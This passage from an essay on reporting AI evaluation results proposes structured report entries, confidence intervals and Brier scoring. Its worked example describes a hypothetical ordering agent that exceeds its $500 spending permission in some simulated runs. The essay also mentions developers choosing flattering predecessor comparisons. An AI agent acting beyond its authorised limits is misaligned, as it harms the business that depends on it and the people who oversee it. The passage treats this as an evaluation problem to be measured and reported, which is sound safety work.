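Two headings in the same report's contents list state Google's findings plainly. One is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A reader could disagree with either claim but would understand it. The conclusions on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, which begin on pages 31, 39 and 72, are headed only "Conclusion" or "Conclusions". Many readers will stop after the executive summary, which starts on page 5, and never reach them.

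### How far the results apply to expert readers

Most people in the weather and climate studies were members of the public. But readers of AI reports include regulators, security staff and other evaluators, who have more time, can look up definitions and can sometimes ask the authors what they meant. Some clearly keep the categories apart. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) avoids the third error by recording that a model had crossed the early-warning threshold for one of two cyber levels but had reached neither level.

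Even experts whose work depends on alerts can misunderstand them. The National Weather Service found that some of its professional partners misunderstood "advisory". In a separate exercise in 2015, one emergency manager wrote that neither the public nor many colleagues understood the difference between three kinds of flood alert. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, treats vague probability words as a problem in intelligence work also, where the readers are usually professionals.

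Readers of AI reports also have a harder task in some respects. Americans have heard the same three weather words from a single agency for years, whereas each AI developer has its own terms and revises them often. A specialist who knows OpenAI's tiers still has to learn Google's. The IPCC has an official number for each phrase, so Budescu could tell who had read it correctly. Google has published no such number for "cannot rule out" or "approaching", so nobody could tell whether an expert had read Argon's summary correctly.

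The direction of these errors is more likely to carry over to AI evaluation reports than the percentages are, especially the tendency to shift estimates towards the middle, which Budescu's team found in every country they studied. We can infer very little about how many regulators would misread a capability tier from the fact that 60.6% of people misread a winter weather advisory in one particular way. Printing numbers beside words takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if it helps experts less than it helped the public.

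A direct test on readers of AI reports would not be expensive. Researchers could give one group the refund assistant's result as "pass, with an advisory", and give another group the current rate, the limit, the expected date of the breach and its probability. They would then ask both groups how bad the problem was, when the rate would reach the limit, how sure the evaluators were and what the shop should do. If the numbers raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 40%, as they did for the climate phrases, about 200 readers in each group would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit engineers and members of the public separately to see whether the engineers read such findings better.

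## A report entry that states each element separately

The refund assistant's rate, limit, expected date of breach and probability, shown side by side, give a reader most of what she needs to judge a pre-failure finding. A full report entry also states who must act and by when, which events call for an earlier re-test, and when the finding expires.

Suppose the shop also uses an AI agent to order stock, and the agent may spend at most $500 per order. In January, evaluators give version 4.2 of the agent 400 simulated ordering tasks. It exceeds its permissions in 3 of them, or 0.75%. The previous version, 4.1, did so in 1 of 400 runs the July before. The limit for this rate is 2%, and the next full test is in six months.

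### "Pass", "medium" and "tripled"

A binary verdict for this finding would be "Permissions: pass". That is correct under simple acceptance, because the observed rate of 0.75% is below the 2% limit, but an agent with no failures in 10,000 runs would get the same verdict. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.2%, which includes the limit. With a guard band, this would be a conditional pass.

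A report that uses tiers might list the finding as "Permissions: medium". A reader can tell that someone thought it deserved more attention than a "low" finding, but not why. The harm might be moderate, the rate might be near its limit, or the evaluators might be unsure of their result.

A report could correctly say that unauthorised orders tripled, but four failures are very weak evidence that the true rate rose. The interval for version 4.1 runs from about 0.04% to 1.4% and overlaps most of the interval for 4.2. If the two versions had the same true rate, four failures would split at least 3–1 against 4.2 about 31% of the time. The true rate for 4.2 could be anything from a quarter of the rate for 4.1 to more than 150 times it.

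### The same finding as a full entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Ordering agent 4.2 with the shop's current system prompt, tools and $500 cap, tested on 12 January |
| Observation | Exceeded its permissions in 3 of 400 runs (0.75%, 95% interval 0.3–2.2%), each on a different task. Version 4.1 did so in 1 of 400 (0.04–1.4%) on the same tasks |
| Limit | Fails if it exceeds its permissions in more than 2% of runs |
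| Severity at the limit | About 20 unauthorised orders a month, which cost about $40 each to cancel. The payment system blocks any order above $5,000 |
| Expected timing | Late June if the rate triples every six months; April next year if it rises by 0.5 points every six months; never if it is stable |
| Confidence | Fairly high that the rate is below 2% now; low that it has risen since 4.1; 30% chance of a breach at the July test if nobody makes a repair |
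| Action | The purchasing manager arranges 1,000 new runs of this test by 28 February |
| Earlier re-test | After a new version, a change to the prompt, tools, suppliers or cap, or more than 15 unauthorised orders in a month |
| Expiry | 12 July |

The three forms support quite different conclusions:

| Question | "Pass" | "Medium" | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measured rate within the limit? | Yes | Unclear | Yes, 0.75% against 2% |
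| Could the true rate be over the limit? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, though probably not |
| Is the agent getting worse? | Unclear | Unclear | The evidence is too weak to tell |
| How much harm would a breach do? | Unclear | A rough idea at best | About $800 a month |
| Should the shop do anything now? | Apparently not | Only if the tier has a set response | Yes, re-test by 28 February |

### The object, the observation and the limit

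The first field lets a reader check whether the entry applies to the product she uses. It has to cover the prompt and tools as well as the model, since the shop could change the prompt or tools without involving the developer. Anthropic also advises evaluators to test through the route their claim is about, so they shouldn't use the API to measure a risk in a consumer chatbot.

Counts are better than a percentage alone for stating the observation, because a reader can calculate a confidence interval from "3 of 400" but not from "0.75%". Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Kumari reports that Anthropic fails a whole simulated conversation if the model gives even one inappropriate response. Under a similar rule, a run in which the ordering agent placed five unauthorised orders would count as one failure. An evaluator who counted orders would get a different rate from the same logs.

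The arrangement of the runs also matters, because the interval assumes 400 independent tasks. If the evaluators had run 80 tasks five times each, all three failures might have come from one task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers there to draft US guidance, explains that a developer can repair an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, but that an agent that fails on different tasks each time is much harder to deal with. The researchers ran each task five times to tell these apart. The shop's evaluators could instead rerun the three failed tasks ten times each, which would add only 30 runs.

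The limit has its own field because readers need to see how far the result is from it, and because the evaluators should have set it before the test. Writing "more than 2%" also makes clear that a result of exactly 2% is not over the limit.

### Harm, timing and confidence

The severity field describes the harm at the limit, since that is the event the entry warns about. It should give both the typical harm and the worst case. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an average can hide a few catastrophic failures among many harmless ones, so they recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. They also read full records of what agents did on a customer-service benchmark and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which nobody could have seen from the final scores.

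The ordering agent's worst case depends on the payment system's $5,000 block. If the shop removed that block, severity would rise sharply, but the failure rate would stay at 0.75%.

The timing field gives a date and the rate of change it assumes, because "late June" alone would suggest knowledge the evaluators don't have. If the failure rate tripled again over six months, it would pass 2% after about 5.4 months and reach 2.25% by the July test. On that assumption, the alert threshold is 0.67%, slightly below the measured rate, so an advisory is due. If the rate rose linearly instead, it would reach 2% after 15 months. Both projections are based on two tests with four failures in total, so the evaluators should label them as scenarios.

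In this example, the rate might rise even though the weights do not degrade over time, because the developer plans an update in the spring and the shop plans to connect the agent to two new suppliers. The forecast applies to whichever version the shop is running in July, although the observation applies only to version 4.2.

The entry contains three claims, and each needs its own statement of confidence. The claim about the present is fairly strong, because an agent with a true rate of 2% would have three or fewer failures in only about 4% of such tests. The claim that the rate has risen is weak. The forecast for July is mostly judgement, and the evaluators put the probability at 30%. A single rating of "medium confidence" for the whole entry would lead readers to trust the first claim too little and the second too much.

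### Action, triggers and expiry

The purchasing manager owns the advisory and has until 28 February. The re-test also needs a rule that she and the evaluators agree on in advance:

- *11 failures or fewer in 1,000 runs*: no further action before July unless a trigger occurs.
- *12 to 20 failures*: the advisory stays open, and a clerk approves any order above $400.
- *More than 20 failures*: the agent fails, and a clerk approves every order.

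If the true rate is still 0.75%, the agent has about a 92% chance of the best result. If the true rate is 2%, that chance is only about 2%. The evaluators ordered the re-test because of the results of the January runs, so they should not add those runs to the total.

Some events should bring the re-test forward. *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, the terms of AI Assurance Lab, a university laboratory that assesses AI systems for medical learners, lists six kinds of change that may require reassessment: a new model or version; changes to instructions or prompts; changes to the sources the system retrieves; changes to safety controls; changes to the intended use or users; and any change that may affect commercial influence, privacy, logging or oversight. The laboratory then decides whether a limited reassessment is enough or the system needs a full one.

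All six are changes that someone makes. A trigger based on results in use can also catch changes that nobody noticed. If the shop places 1,000 orders a month, an agent with a true rate of 0.75% will exceed 15 unauthorised orders in about one month in 200, while an agent with a true rate of 2% will do so in about five months in six. The shop can count these orders from its invoices at almost no cost.

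An expiry date stops people from quoting an old result for or against the developer. Next November, the developer should not be able to advertise the January pass, and a competitor should not be able to cite the January warning. But the advisory's duty to act should not lapse on the 12th if the July test is late, because that would leave the agent with no conditions. The simplest default is for a clerk to approve every order until the shop has a new result.

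### What existing guidance requires

Several organisations have published guidance on what evaluators should report. The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but think much of it would suit other subjects. It covers how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are.

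NIST, the US standards agency, announced a voluntary draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover the design of safety tests as much as the reporting. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's three priorities as defining the measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty.

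In the table, a dash means that the checklist, the terms or published accounts of the guidance include no such item.

| Field | STREAM | NIST draft | Anthropic | AI Assurance Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Exact model version and active safeguards | Test settings | Test configuration | Version, configuration and dates |
| Observation with uncertainty | Yes, with the number of runs | Yes | Yes | Findings, but no interval |
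| Limit | Results that would rule a capability in or out | — | — | Criteria set in advance |
| Severity | The threat the test relates to | Worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice | Whether responses make harm more likely | Any severity classes used |
| Timing with assumed rate | Predictions of near-term performance | — | — | — |
| Confidence | What would falsify the conclusions, and any notable disagreements | Qualified claims | Checks of AI graders against experts | Limitations of the findings |
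| Action with owner and date | — | — | — | Suggestions for repair and monitoring |
| Earlier re-test | — | — | — | Six kinds of change |
| Expiry | — | — | — | — |

All four cover the object, and three of them require a measure of uncertainty. None requires a named owner with a deadline or an expiry date. AI Assurance Lab comes closest to setting an expiry date, because its findings apply only to the version and configuration it assessed, but a report on a system that never changed could stay in use for years. The laboratory also states that its assessment gives no assurance of future performance. That disclaimer is fair, but a customer deciding whether to keep a product still needs someone to estimate how it will perform.

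Only STREAM has an item on timing. A developer could satisfy it by predicting that its next model will score higher, without giving a date, a rate of change or the distance to a limit. Still, McCaslin and colleagues see public results partly as a way to give others time to prepare safeguards, which is also the purpose of an advisory.

The gaps are understandable, since most of this guidance is about measuring well, and assigning work to a shop's purchasing manager is a matter for contracts. The guidance is often narrower still. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It leaves out the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, and the ordering agent's permissions test is both.

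The STREAM item on falsification would be the most useful to copy into advisories. For the ordering agent, the evaluators could write in January that their forecast of a breach will count as correct if the July test records more than 20 failures in 1,000 runs. Without a sentence like that, people in July could argue about whether the warning was right.

### Scoring past advisories

Anyone can check forecasts once they have clear outcomes. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

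Suppose that over several years evaluators issue 40 advisories and give each a 30% chance of becoming serious, meaning that the problem crosses its limit by the next full test. Four do. The score is:

(4 × 0.7² + 36 × 0.3²) / 40 = 0.13

If they had said 10% every time, it would have been:

(4 × 0.9² + 36 × 0.1²) / 40 = 0.09

The 10% forecast fits the results better than the 30% forecast, and bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If each advisory had a 30% chance of becoming serious and the advisories were independent, four or fewer would become serious in only about one in 400 such sets. But advisories about the same developer's products may well share a cause, which would make bad luck a more plausible explanation.

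The score is comparable only with those of other forecasts for the same advisories, because events with a probability near 50% are harder to predict than rare ones. If 12 of the 40 had become serious, the 30% forecast would have been exactly right on average, yet its score would have been 0.21.

Giving every advisory the same number also discards information about which ones are more likely to become serious. Suppose the evaluators had given 30% to ten of the 40 advisories and 3% to the other 30, and that three of the ten and one of the 30 became serious. Their score would have been 0.077, better than the score for a flat 10%, because they had given the higher probability to three of the four that became serious. A developer with limited staff would gain more from these separate estimates than from a correct average.

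The Brier score also rewards honesty. An evaluator who believes the chance of failure is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 30%, whereas scoring her only on missed failures would encourage her to exaggerate the risk. Princeton University researchers recommend scoring rules of this kind for testing whether AI agents can predict their own failures, and evaluators could reasonably accept the same test.

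Scoring only the advisories misses the problems that evaluators never warned about. If ten products crossed a limit and only four had an advisory, the other six should count against the evaluators. Evaluators would therefore need to record a forecast for every measured risk, including those they think are very unlikely to grow. Most of those forecasts could be a single number in a spreadsheet.

### When the warning prompts a repair

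As with MOT advisories, repairs can make a good forecast look wrong. Suppose developers repaired 25 of the 40 problems because of the warnings, and none of those crossed its limit. The four problems that crossed their limits were among the 15 that nobody repaired, a rate of 27%, which is very close to the 30% forecast. For those 15 alone, the 30% forecast scores 0.20 and the 10% forecast scores 0.22, so the evaluators who had looked too pessimistic now have the better score.

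Leaving out the repaired cases does not fully solve the problem, because developers choose which cases to repair. If they repaired the 25 most worrying cases, the remaining 15 were the mildest, and 30% was probably too low for the whole group. If they instead chose the 25 that were easiest to fix, 30% could have been too high or too low.

For each advisory, evaluators should keep the original forecast and the result that would confirm it, and the developer should record what it repaired, when, and whether the advisory was the reason. A measurement just before the repair is especially useful, since it shows whether the problem had been growing as predicted. Evaluators can also give two forecasts from the start, such as 30% without a repair and 5% with one, and score whichever applies.

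AI evaluators have an advantage over MOT testers here because a developer can keep a copy of the unrepaired agent, whereas a worn tyre is gone once the garage replaces it. In July, the evaluators could run that copy in a closed test environment with the shop's new suppliers and current mix of orders, and see whether it would have crossed the limit. They would not learn how an unrepaired successor would have behaved, because nobody built one.

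When faults are minor and engineers can't repair them all at once, the developer could also choose at random which to repair first. The faults not yet repaired at the next test would then be a fair comparison group. Nobody should do this with a fault that could seriously hurt people.

### Choosing a flattering predecessor

The entry compares version 4.2 with 4.1. Suppose the developer had also tested version 4.0, which exceeded its permissions in 6 of 400 runs. The developer's marketing department could then say that unauthorised orders had halved since 4.0, while a critic could say they had tripled since 4.1. Both would be quoting real results, but the intervals for all three versions overlap.

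The choice also affects the forecast. With 4.0 in the series, the rate went from 1.5% to 0.25% and then 0.75%, which looks much more like noise around a steady level than tripling every six months, so the evaluators would have to lower their 30% estimate.

Zvi Mowshowitz raised the same problem when he complained about Google's comparisons for Gemini 4 Argon. In the STREAM paper, McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that compared their models' general capabilities with competitors' outdated scores, and others that tried several variants of a model on a capability benchmark. They warn that the same could happen with safety results. A developer might also test the new model with its safeguards on and compare it with an older one tested without them.

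A fixed rule would prevent most of this. The evaluators could always show the immediate predecessor and every other version tested in the past two years, whatever the results. A reader who sees 6, 1 and 3 failures is unlikely to conclude that failures have tripled.

The versions also need the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare versions or dates. It allows more freedom with prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. For the ordering agent, the evaluators should keep the shop's prompt, since they want to know how the agent behaves in the shop. If they have improved their grader since July, they should apply the new one to version 4.1's old logs. If the old grader missed even one breach, the number of breaches may have risen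 by only half instead of tripling.

Even a fair comparison depends on the test. In a passage Ryan quotes, Anthropic says "safer than its predecessor" means a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". An agent could improve on these 400 tasks and get worse at something they don't cover.

### What longer entries cost

A report with 60 findings and nine fields for each would have 540 fields to fill in and read. Evaluators often work in a hurry, and a form that takes an hour per finding could take time from testing. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template partly for this reason, but evaluators still need judgement to make a forecast.

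Most findings don't need a full entry. If the whole interval is well below the limit and nobody expects much change, one line with the count and the limit is enough. A full entry is worthwhile when the limit lies inside the interval or the rate is above its alert threshold. It should still start with a short version for busy managers, such as "Passes now. 30% chance of exceeding its limit by July. Re-test by 28 February."

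Detail can also help attackers. If the entry included the exact orders that made the agent overspend, a dishonest supplier could copy them. STREAM proposes leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The purchasing manager would still need the full entry.

The evaluators should also compare the cost of the re-test with the harm it might prevent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, so the shop can't assume that 200 runs would be enough. If a simulated run costs 20 cents, 1,000 runs cost $200, which is reasonable when a breach would cost about $800 a month. At $2 a run, they would cost $2,000, and the purchasing manager should look for something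 cheaper. All three failures in January were orders above the cap, so she could ask whether the payment system can reject any order over $500 from the agent.
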